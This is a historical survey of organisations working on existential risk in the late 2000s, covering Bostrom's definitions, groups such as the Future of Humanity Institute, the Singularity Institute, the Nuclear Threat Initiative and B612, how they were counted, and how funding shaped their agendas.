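# Organisations working on existential risk in the late 2000s, and the case for a single comprehensive body

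## What existential risk meant, and where the groups came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and defined it as a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Between about 2005 and 2011, a handful of small organisations in Britain and the United States said openly that they worked on such risks. The best known were the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that Bostrom directed, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American charity concerned with machines more capable than people. A third, the Lifeboat Foundation, tried to cover every existential risk. The groups used the same terms, though not always consistently, and their social circles largely overlapped.

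### Three terms and three cases

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined existential risks as those that are both global in scope and terminal in intensity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, and it can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly they are affected. A risk is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if the harm kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a fatal crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, so it is not an existential risk.

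A third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. On his account, the first atomic bomb test therefore counts as an existential risk. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but that knowledge came too late to inform the decision to test.

Existential risk should be distinguished from two related terms. An extinction-level risk could kill every human being. "Global catastrophic risk" is a much looser term, which Bostrom and Ćirković use in *Global catastrophic risks*, a 2008 essay collection, for anything that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The Future of Humanity Institute gave rough bounds on its website. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza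 pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would. The institute did not yet see a need to set a threshold between the two.

| Outcome | Global catastrophe? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war that kills 99 per cent of people | Yes | No | Only if the survivors never recover |
| A war that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world tyranny that never ends | Yes | No | Yes |

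The top right entry is the awkward one. Although one per cent of the world's population in 2008 was nearly 70 million people, Bostrom was not certain that a collapsed civilisation would recover. He thought earlier generations may have used up too much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore that a primitive society would need to rebuild, though he added that rebuilding might be easier if enough technical knowledge survived. He also thought nobody could be sure that an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors, so he included the risk of such a war in his list, but not a war between India and Pakistan.

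Whether a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. A Nazi-style Reich that fell after ten years would be horrible, but it would be an endurable risk in Bostrom's sense because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt might last forever, and that would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

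Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, uses "existential risk" for events after which humanity no longer exists, and notes that Bostrom defines it differently. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, object that Bostrom's definition sets the threshold needlessly high and puts mass suffering that humanity survives in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Still, the objection has some force, because the grid by itself gives no reason to devote special effort to risks in the global, terminal box.

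In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent nearly all of human history.

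Anyone who accepts this has reason to found a group specifically to prevent the second war. Some years later, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* put figures on the same idea. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing the chance of losing all those lives by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would therefore save an expected 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. The institute wrote "at least ten times the value of a billion human lives", which is a hundred times too many and appears to be a mistake. The argument holds only if people who may never exist count, and the institute conceded that philosophers have no consensus on that.

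It is less clear that Parfit inspired the founders. Bostrom did not include him in his 2002 reference list, and referred readers to John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) for the ethics of extinction. According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* article, the comparison led many effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time) to work on extinction. But most of them were a generation later than the founders.

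### Bombs, nanotechnology and transhumanists

People had warned of human extinction long before 2002. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race, and the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs grew out of it. Veterans of the Manhattan Project had started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which kept the Doomsday Clock. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy at one point put the chance of war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. All of this concerned nuclear war, though, and the people who campaigned against it did not see their work as addressing a general class of risks.

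The next warning concerned nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which described machines that would build things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute that same year to prepare the world for the technology and help introduce it safely. The fear was that self-copying machines the size of bacteria could eat or poison the biosphere. Many chemists thought the idea fanciful, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible. Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but admitted that mainstream nanotechnologists wanted no association with it. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to a much larger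 public with his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

Drexler's readers overlapped heavily with the transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and the bounds of human intelligence. They call the much-enhanced beings who might result "posthuman". Bostrom traces the organised movement to Max More and Tom Morrow, who published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Many people first met these ideas on the institute's email list in the mid-1990s. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to free the movement from what critics called cultishness.

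The new association's mission included risk from the start, though only as a secondary point. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Announcement*, a message inviting people to join, that the association would make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies it favoured. People who expect machine superintelligence and molecular factories within a lifetime have more reason than most to ask what happens if these technologies go wrong.

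### The paper of 2002

Bostrom first gave his paper in April 2001, at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. Bostrom's message of May 2001, which he signed from the philosophy department at Yale, announced a presentable version and warned people going to the Transvision conference in Berlin that they would hear it again there. To Foresight's readers, Bostrom, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, suggested that it might grow into a white paper for the institute. It finally came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which was the World Transhumanist Association's own journal under a new name. (Oxford's library lists the article as peer reviewed.)

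The acknowledgements show how small this community was. Bostrom thanked Joy; Robin Hanson, an economist and regular on the Extropy list; and Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute the year before the Palo Alto talk. He also referred readers to a text on "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the institute's founders, for more on badly designed superintelligence. Friendly AI was the institute's term for highly capable AI designed to have goals that are good for humanity.

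Most of the paper is a catalogue in four parts:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, whether by accident or on purpose.
- **Crunches** leave human life going on in some form but permanently stop it from becoming posthuman.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world, but one that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow declines in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

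Bostrom ranked the bangs by his rough sense of their likelihood, to give people something to argue with. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. For example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called that figure a "subjective opinion" and added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at 1 per cent.

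The catalogue reflects the transhumanist movement it came from. A crunch destroys the chance of becoming posthuman, so a world that stayed for ever at roughly today's level of technology would count as an existential disaster, however pleasant it was. The Future of Humanity Institute later explained that "humanity" did not mean the biological species, so our replacement by intelligent machines would not necessarily be a catastrophe, although it might be if their lives were far worse than ours. Many people would reject both claims but could still accept nearly all the bangs in the catalogue, since the objections to a nuclear war or an engineered plague don't depend on transhumanism.

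The practical part of the paper was at least as important for the later organisations. Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management fails for existential risks, because societies learn to handle dangers such as fires and epidemics by trial and error, and no one can learn from an error that ends everything. Protection is also a global public good that benefits people not yet born, so no single country has enough reason to pay for it. He asked for more research and complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He also wanted governments and researchers to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence, though dangerous, might be worth having early, because it could help with nanotechnology and other threats, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In a footnote he argued that a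 million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risk, but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

### From a paper to a handful of organisations

Two established figures soon wrote about versions of the subject for general readers. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Richard Posner, a United States appeals court judge and legal scholar, followed in November 2004 with *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Matthew Rendall, a scholar at the University of Nottingham, Posner put the cost of human extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is a little under $100,000 for each of the about 6.4 billion people then alive, so the figure can include only a modest amount for the future generations that dominate Parfit's reasoning. Posner still thought preventing extinction was worth heavy spending.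 His book also discussed the danger from AI, and *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, quotes a later judgement by the Singularity Institute's successor that his analysis seemed intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The worry therefore extended beyond the one mailing list from which most of the people who built organisations around it came.

The years from 2005 to 2011 can be treated as one period because groups devoted to existential risk existed by then, but there were very few of them. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. The Singularity Institute was older, but according to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and the wording changed in 2007 as its mission shifted towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. A few years after 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that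 people were trying to set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and that others were founding the Future of Life Institute. The technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders in the early years, whereas Open Philanthropy, a far larger grant-maker, made AI safety a focus area only in 2016. The exact boundaries of the period are a matter of convenience, and *Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as a single period.

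Unless another source is cited, the dates below for the transhumanist and nanotechnology bodies come from Bostrom, and the dates for the other two come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

- **1986:** Drexler and Peterson found the Foresight Institute.
- **1992:** More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute.
- **Early 1998:** Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom sent out the first announcement on 2 February.
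- **27 July 2000:** Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
- **2004:** The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank from the same milieu, opens.
- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford. The institute itself dates its work on existential risk from 2006.

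## Which groups worked on extinction-level risks

Around 2008, three or four groups said that they worked on existential risk. The count rises to several dozen if it includes every group whose work bore on something that could kill every human being, whatever the group called that work. This broader count would include a disarmament campaign whose members had never heard of Bostrom's paper.

### Counting by label and by subject

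Nobody in 2008 counted the groups that described themselves as working on existential risk. The nearest thing to a count dates from September 2013, when staff of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, interviewed Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. According to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), he named five bodies that "explicitly identify as working on existential risk". They were his own institute; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute; the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which had existential risk as one of its subject categories; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Victoria Krakovna's *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, a set of slides from about 2014, gives the founding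 years of the last two as 2011 and 2012. That leaves three for 2008, or four with the Lifeboat Foundation, which Shulman did not mention.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's directory (Barrett, Baum and colleagues, 2013) is the best starting point for a count by subject. It listed 131 organisations in July 2013, up from 117 the previous December. They include the Pugwash conferences, Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the World Health Organization's outbreak alert service, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Spaceguard Foundation, which promotes the search for dangerous asteroids. Several are decades older than the Future of Humanity Institute, and the government agencies are far larger than it.

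The total of 131 is too high for extinction-level risks, because the compilers included anyone who did some work on global catastrophic risk, a wider class. The list includes the US Department of Defense and the Blue Brain Project, which aimed to reconstruct a brain and model it on a supercomputer. The entries also differ in scale, since the whole US intelligence community, with its seventeen organisations, counts as one. There are odd gaps, such as NASA, which had sponsored searches that had already found most of the asteroids a kilometre across, according to *Science*'s *The Save-the-World Foundation* (2013). When the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute announced the first edition, it said that most of the entries were American and that it had probably missed many elsewhere. "Several dozen" is therefore a guess at how many would remain under stricter criteria.

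The two ways of counting differ even more in total budget than in number of groups. GiveWell's 2014 investigation of global catastrophic risks put the combined budgets of the groups that worked on such risks in general at "a few million dollars a year". The two largest, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, had about $1.1 million each. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* put the budget of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which counts only if groups are classified by subject, at $17–18 million a year, several times as much as all the small groups together. Major American foundations were giving about $30 million a year for work on nuclear weapons, and governments spent billions.

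People tend to prefer the count that suits their argument. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Organization Directory Updates* called the institute's directory "Exhibit A" against the "myth" that global catastrophic risk was a fringe topic nobody cared about. Someone asking donors for money would rather cite the short list, which makes the field look neglected. Both counts can be right, because thousands of people worked on influenza or on warheads, but very few asked which dangers could cause human extinction and how those dangers compared. Shulman knew of no major philanthropist who gave in this area mainly to benefit future generations.

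The phrase "could kill everyone" also leaves open how likely extinction has to be. Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, but Shulman thought extinction or permanent collapse looked unlikely even after such a war. If any chance above zero is enough, nearly everyone working on weapons or infectious disease qualifies because of the subject they work on. If the chance has to be substantial, much of the disarmament movement drops out, and the two counts come closer together.

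### Six hard cases

**The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.** Chris Phoenix, a former software engineer in Arizona, and Mike Treder, who had a background in business and non-profit work in New York, founded the center in December 2002 (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). They had got to know each other by email and had still never met when Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* profiled them. They wanted to raise awareness of the benefits and dangers of molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom), speed up the study of its consequences and help plan for its responsible use. In August 2005 they recruited a task force, which had more than sixty members according to the encyclopedia entry *Center for Responsible Nanotechnology*. The organisation itself stayed tiny, and in November 2007 its home page still described it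 as "completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions".

The center's founders, Treder and Phoenix, used the language of global catastrophic risk. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a paper for an Oxford conference, they warned of an arms race leading to global war, of worldwide oppressive government and of "radically enhanced intelligences". They also wrote the nanotechnology chapter, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), for the essay collection that Bostrom co-edited. It would be easy to include the center on the basis of its subject by pointing to "grey goo", self-copying machines that might eat the biosphere. Grey goo was among the 11 risks in a report the center issued in 2003 (KurzweilAI, *Dealing with future nanotech dangers*, 2003), but it was never the founders' main worry.

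Phoenix explained why in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Grey goo would have no practical use, and making it would take several hard advances, although he thought somebody would probably try eventually. He was more afraid of weapons. A factory that copies itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, since thirty doublings give about 1.07 billion. A country that saw a rival nearing this ability might attack first. The center's work therefore bears on extinction, but mainly through the risk of a war, and it is uncertain how deadly that war would be. Phoenix had also changed his mind about the safest way to develop the technology, and now preferred gradual, public work by hobbyists and academics to a secret government programme. He still gave his title as the center's director of research, but Treder had left. Aging Analytics' *Mike Treder*,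 a short directory entry, lists him as executive director for six years, which would mean he left in about 2008.

Drexler and Peterson's **Foresight Institute** was by far the oldest of the nanotechnology bodies, and Northeastern University Library credits it in a subject guide as the first organisation to educate society about both the benefits and the risks of nanotechnology. It was small but not poorly funded, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists its 2013 revenue as $814,135 and its assets as $945,461. GiveWell's researchers could find no figures for Phoenix and Treder's center. Krakovna describes Foresight as holding annual conferences and concentrating on advancing nanotechnology, and puts it among the "less focused" groups.

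A weakness of counting groups by subject is that it doesn't distinguish those that increase a danger from those that reduce it. Foresight's people wanted both to bring about a dangerous technology and to make it safe, and GiveWell's researchers were uncertain whether faster progress would be desirable. The same test would admit a weapons laboratory, and Barrett and colleagues did include the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which they described as leading research on "warfighting technologies". Foresight belongs in this history because of whom it brought together and what it warned of in 1986, whether or not it reduced any risk.

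**The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.** This think tank, which opened in 2004, is the only one of the six that listed existential risk as a heading for its work, though it was one of several. Its people studied and debated which technologies society should develop, and recommended policies to get the best out of them. In a typical institute article, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Treder pointed out that every significant nation relies on others for trade or security, and asked what would happen to peace if molecular manufacturing removed that dependence. This is a serious question about war, but it doesn't depend on the idea of extinction.

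Treder later became the institute's managing director. He also sat on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Mike Treder* page shows that he wrote for that magazine. He was therefore connected with four of the organisations in this section, so the number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

**The Nuclear Threat Initiative.** In 2000 the media owner Ted Turner, alarmed by news reports about weapons of mass destruction, asked the former US senator Sam Nunn to join him in starting a private foundation. After six months of study, they decided that a private body could achieve something in a field that governments control and keep secret. The foundation began work in 2001 on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Funding was less of a problem for it than for other groups. It announced in *Pete Peterson and Warren Buffett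 to Provide Major Gift* that the two donors had each committed $2.5 million for 2008 and the same again for 2009.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2008 Annual Report* (2009) describes projects that no group on the short list could have attempted. In September 2008 the initiative helped set up an institute in Vienna to improve security at nuclear sites. It had pledged $50 million towards an international reserve of reactor fuel, so that countries would have less reason to enrich their own uranium. The pledge depended on others contributing $100 million, and governments later promised $107 million. The initiative also supported a disease surveillance network shared by Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority, which had already detected outbreaks of salmonella, mumps and avian flu. It coordinated a campaign for a world without nuclear weapons, which grew out of a January 2007 newspaper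 article by Nunn, Henry Kissinger and two other former American officials.

Much of this work has little to do with extinction, since a stolen bomb could destroy a city and a salmonella outbreak would do less harm. The initiative's work most relevant to extinction concerns the thousands of American and Russian nuclear weapons on missiles ready for immediate launch. Its staff thought the risk of an accidental or unauthorised exchange was not much lower than in the Cold War, and possibly higher. Its work on pandemics may also qualify. Only a minority of its projects seem to address extinction-level risks, but a minority of $17 million could still exceed the whole budget of the Future of Humanity Institute.

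**The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.** The *Bulletin* was founded in 1945 and has run the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Of the six groups, its subject fits most clearly, since all-out nuclear war has always been its main concern. Kennette Benedict, its executive director in 2008, told the Nuclear Museum (2016) that she had helped bring it into the digital age and add climate change to its subjects. But it was not thriving. In *The Bulletin's Slow Decline* (2008), a blogger complained that the January/February print issue had failed to appear, without any announcement, and blamed a lack of advertising, falling print readership and the difficult move to the web. The masthead printed later that year lists about ten names.

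Shulman seems to have been unsure how to classify the *Bulletin*. He placed it with groups that work on global catastrophes "but not typically existential risk", then described it as concerned with both. Barrett and colleagues left it out of their first directory and added it only in 2013. If specialists could overlook the makers of the Doomsday Clock, they probably overlooked many other groups. The magazine did recover. On its eightieth anniversary, Mecklin (2025) called it large, successful and growing, though as its editor he is not a neutral judge.

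The astronauts Ed Lu and Rusty Schweickart founded the **B612 Foundation** in 2002 with the astrophysicist Piet Hut and the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, and named it after the asteroid in *The Little Prince*. Lu later described its early resources as "four guys and a website and tens of dollars". For its first decade, the founders and their colleagues studied how to push an asteroid off a collision course, given at least ten years' warning. Lu and a fellow astronaut devised one of the two leading methods, the "gravity tractor", in which a spacecraft hovers near the asteroid and the slight gravitational pull between them gradually changes the asteroid's orbit. The other was to ram the asteroid. The founders also pressed NASA, often harshly, to search for asteroids faster.

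In 2008 the B612 Foundation was working on an extinction-level risk, since deflection could in principle save humanity from a very large asteroid. The space telescope it proposed later is more famous but has a weaker claim to address such a risk. In the 2010s the foundation tried to raise $450 million for the telescope, which would find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres and perhaps half of those down to 40 metres. A 40-metre object could destroy a large city but would not cause human extinction, and astronomers had already found most of the kilometre-sized objects. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* quotes an official American estimate that the remaining risk was equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year. The foundation did not raise the money, and *B612 Foundation Loses Partnership With NASA; Asteroids Not a Significant Risk*, a post by StartsWithABang on the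 news site Slashdot, reported that NASA had withdrawn. The foundation continued with private donors and a research arm, which its *Annual Progress Report 2019* (2019) calls the Asteroid Institute.

### Research and advocacy

Research here means working out how a catastrophe could happen or how to prevent it, and advocacy means persuading other people to act. Phoenix and Treder did both, and described their work that way. B612 studied asteroid deflection and lobbied for a better search. The Nuclear Threat Initiative commissioned research, including *Securing the Bomb 2008*, which it used to press for a partnership with Russia (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2008). It also ran its own projects as models for governments to copy, because governments had most of the money and authority. The *Bulletin* is a publisher, but its clock, set a few minutes from midnight, is clearly advocacy.

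The groups on the short list did proportionately more research. This may be partly because campaigners need something definite to ask for. Shulman observed that funding more of the work astronomers already did on asteroids was productive, and that a bad policy could not make an impact more likely. Nuclear policy was more complicated because some options might backfire, but the missiles existed and people could count them. In 2008, nobody could have given a government a comparable list of requests about superintelligence.

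The table lists the known founding years and sizes. Most of the sizes date from after 2008, and a blank means no reliable figure is available.

| Group | Founded | Risks covered | Research or advocacy | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Large risks in general | Mainly research | $1.1 million a year, 12 full-time posts (2013) |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | AI | Mainly research | About $1.1 million a year (2014) |
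| Lifeboat Foundation | | All existential risks | Mainly advocacy | |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Global catastrophic risks in general | Mainly research | |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | Molecular manufacturing | Both | Two founders, plus a task force of over sixty |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Nanotechnology and similar advances | Mainly advocacy | Revenue of $0.8 million (2013) |
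| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | 2004 | Emerging technologies | Both | |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2001 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; epidemics | Both, and direct projects | $17–18 million a year (mid-2010s) |
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | 1945 | Nuclear weapons, climate change, life sciences | Both, through publishing | About ten staff (2008) |
| B612 Foundation | 2002 | Asteroids | Both | Four founders |

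### The lists that insiders drew up

People in the field listed the organisations they took seriously for donors and newcomers. The Existential Risk Reduction Career Network, a group for people who intended to give away a substantial part of their income, named the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation as examples of where they might donate. After a reader objected that Lifeboat did not appear to do anything useful, the person who maintained the front page promised to amend it.

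Lifeboat does not appear on a forum list from January 2012, which survives in a repost called *Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The list includes the Future of Humanity Institute, the Singularity Institute, FutureTech and Leverage Research, with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as a new arrival. The field had grown less than this list suggests, because FutureTech was an Oxford programme that the Future of Humanity Institute had spun off in 2011, and Leverage Research consisted of people who had worked at the Singularity Institute or had close contact with it. The compiler had also heard of several people who were trying to start something new. Only one of these efforts, Huw Price's at Cambridge, appears on later lists.

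GiveWell's list of February 2014 has seven names: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, MIRI, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation, which was then very new. GiveWell's researchers called their work "rather cursory". It consisted mainly of the interview with Shulman and a conversation with Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so the list is not an independent survey. *A Conversation with Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013) records the second conversation. Only Shulman had named the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and MIRI. Lifeboat returned to the list on Baum's suggestion alone, as did the Global Challenges Foundation's inclusion. GiveWell dealt separately with Baum's remaining suggestion, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which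 had made grants of roughly $10 million in 2011, mainly for climate change.

Krakovna is more selective in her slides. She describes the Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in full. She lists Foresight as "less focused", along with the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Federation of American Scientists and JASON, a group of scientists who advise on defence. She calls the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and Lifeboat "less active", and does not mention the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

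Only the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute (under its earlier or later name) are on all five lists, which come from the career network, the forum, Shulman, GiveWell and Krakovna. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is on every list made since its founding. Leverage Research is on only one. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies is on two, and both entries trace back to Shulman. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the *Bulletin* and B612 are on none, although Shulman mentioned the first two as working on related problems.

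In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, listed 19 bodies in *Organisations working on multiple global catastrophic risks*, including the *Bulletin*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Lifeboat and the Brookings Institution. He did not include MIRI, presumably because it worked only on AI. Armstrong thought bodies covering several risks were rare because a group first needs something like the concept of a global catastrophic risk, and most do not have it. When a reader questioned why he had counted chemical weapons among the risks, he replied that he did not think they had catastrophic potential but could not dismiss out of hand the view that they did.

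The compilers had a stake in who was listed. Shulman and Baum each named his own institute, which was reasonable because both clearly belonged. It was harder to notice the groups that compilers never thought of. In *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources*, Turchin complained that a later map by Andrew Critch left out groups that shared the aim of preventing existential risks but had a different view of where the risks came from. He also observed that small organisations courted MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and tended to ignore one another. Turchin was an outsider trying to get such groups noticed, so he had an interest in making the complaint. But it fits the pattern of the lists, so a group's absence from them is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

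## A university institute for large risks in general: the Future of Humanity Institute

A general-risk group studies or campaigns on large risks as a class and chooses which of them to work on. The Future of Humanity Institute is the obvious example, because everyone who listed the organisations in the field in this period included it. But catastrophic risk was only one of its four initial research programmes, and in the first few years its staff probably put more effort into the ethics of human enhancement (using technology to make people cleverer, healthier or longer-lived).

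### Martin's gift and the four programmes

The money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard of Martin's plan to fund research on the future at Oxford through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Staff later told a story that Oxford had seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received, which created the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School.

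According to Sandberg's (2024) *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the school's first round of support for Bostrom's institute was £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the size of Martin's gift. The initial grant was for three years and paid for only a few people. Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The school's other institutes dealt with specific topics, while Bostrom's was meant to look out for long-term issues that cut across them.

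The Future of Humanity Institute listed four programmes in its founding announcement. The table shows them alongside the main work its staff had done by 2008.

| Programme announced in 2005 | Related work by 2008 |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risks | A paper on doomsday accidents in physics (2005); a workshop on existential risk; the book and conference of 2008 |
| Maximising human potential | ENHANCE, a European project on human enhancement (2006–2008) |
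| Ethics and public perception of human enhancement | ENHANCE again; a paper on bias in favour of the status quo (2006) |
| Impacts of future technologies and human transformation | A workshop (2007) and technical roadmap (2008) on copying a human brain into a computer |

Two of the four programmes were about enhancement, and a third was about the long-term consequences of changing human nature. AI appeared once, next to molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology. This focus is roughly what one would expect, since Bostrom and Sandberg came from the same transhumanist circle. Sandberg had been on the Extropy email list. Both men lodged for a while in Derek Parfit's house, but Bostrom had written his paper on existential risk before he came to Oxford, so their stay there doesn't show whether Parfit inspired it.

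ENHANCE, which the European Union funded, was the institute's first major project. The Oxford researchers, who included staff of the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled the part on cognitive enhancement. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, they held workshops on the subject in May 2006 and March 2007. The timeline also lists four research fellows who had joined by the end of 2006. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics, and Sandberg on several topics. Only Rafaela Hillerbrand joined specifically to work on decisions under risk and uncertainty.

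Sandberg writes that the staff's interests settled over time into three areas: enhancement and other transformative technologies, catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for thinking about very uncertain matters. Methods had not been a separate programme in 2005, but they turned out to be closely tied to the work on risk. One example is the paper on doomsday accidents that Bostrom wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark. Some people had worried that an event in high-energy physics might destroy the Earth or even a much larger region of space. The Earth's survival for billions of years is much weaker evidence than it seems that such events are rare, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however common the disasters are. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a new upper limit on the frequency of these events that takes this effect into account.

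Sandberg, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković later applied the same reasoning to natural disasters in a paper titled "Anthropic Shadow". A big enough catastrophe in our recent geological or evolutionary past would have prevented us from existing, so we should not expect to find traces of one. Estimates of the danger based on the geological record alone are therefore likely to be too low. The journal's editors named the paper the best of the year, according to *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the University of Oxford's case study of the practical effects of Bostrom's research. The argument applies to a whole class of risks, and a specialist on volcanoes or asteroids would have had less reason to look for it.

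The definition of a general-risk group fits part of the institute very well, but not all of it. The first programme covered what the biggest threats to human survival were, how probable they were and whether there were cost-effective ways to reduce them, which are questions someone choosing among risks would ask. But Sandberg collects the mission statements from the institute's website between 2005 and 2020, and none of them contains the word "risk". They refer to "big picture questions" and humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom described the agenda in April 2006 as "opportunistic", meaning that staff would take up whatever questions they could analyse and whose answers would most help humanity to navigate its future. An institute with that policy will study extinction only for as long as that looks like the best use of its time.

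### How funding shaped the agenda

The institute was short of money in its early years, with only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg says that staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. The same pressure affected hiring, because people from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels and had to be able to understand a candidate's work. Staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. For ENHANCE, they tried to produce the reports the funder had asked for while protecting some time for the questions they cared about.

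Sandberg also quotes a comment on the forum Less Wrong by an unnamed member of the institute. Somebody had apparently complained that the institute's work was too scattered. The writer blamed a lack of unrestricted funds, saying that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and that this forces people to do work less relevant to the problems they think important. The writer added that it would be unfortunate if private donors then took that work as a reason not to give.

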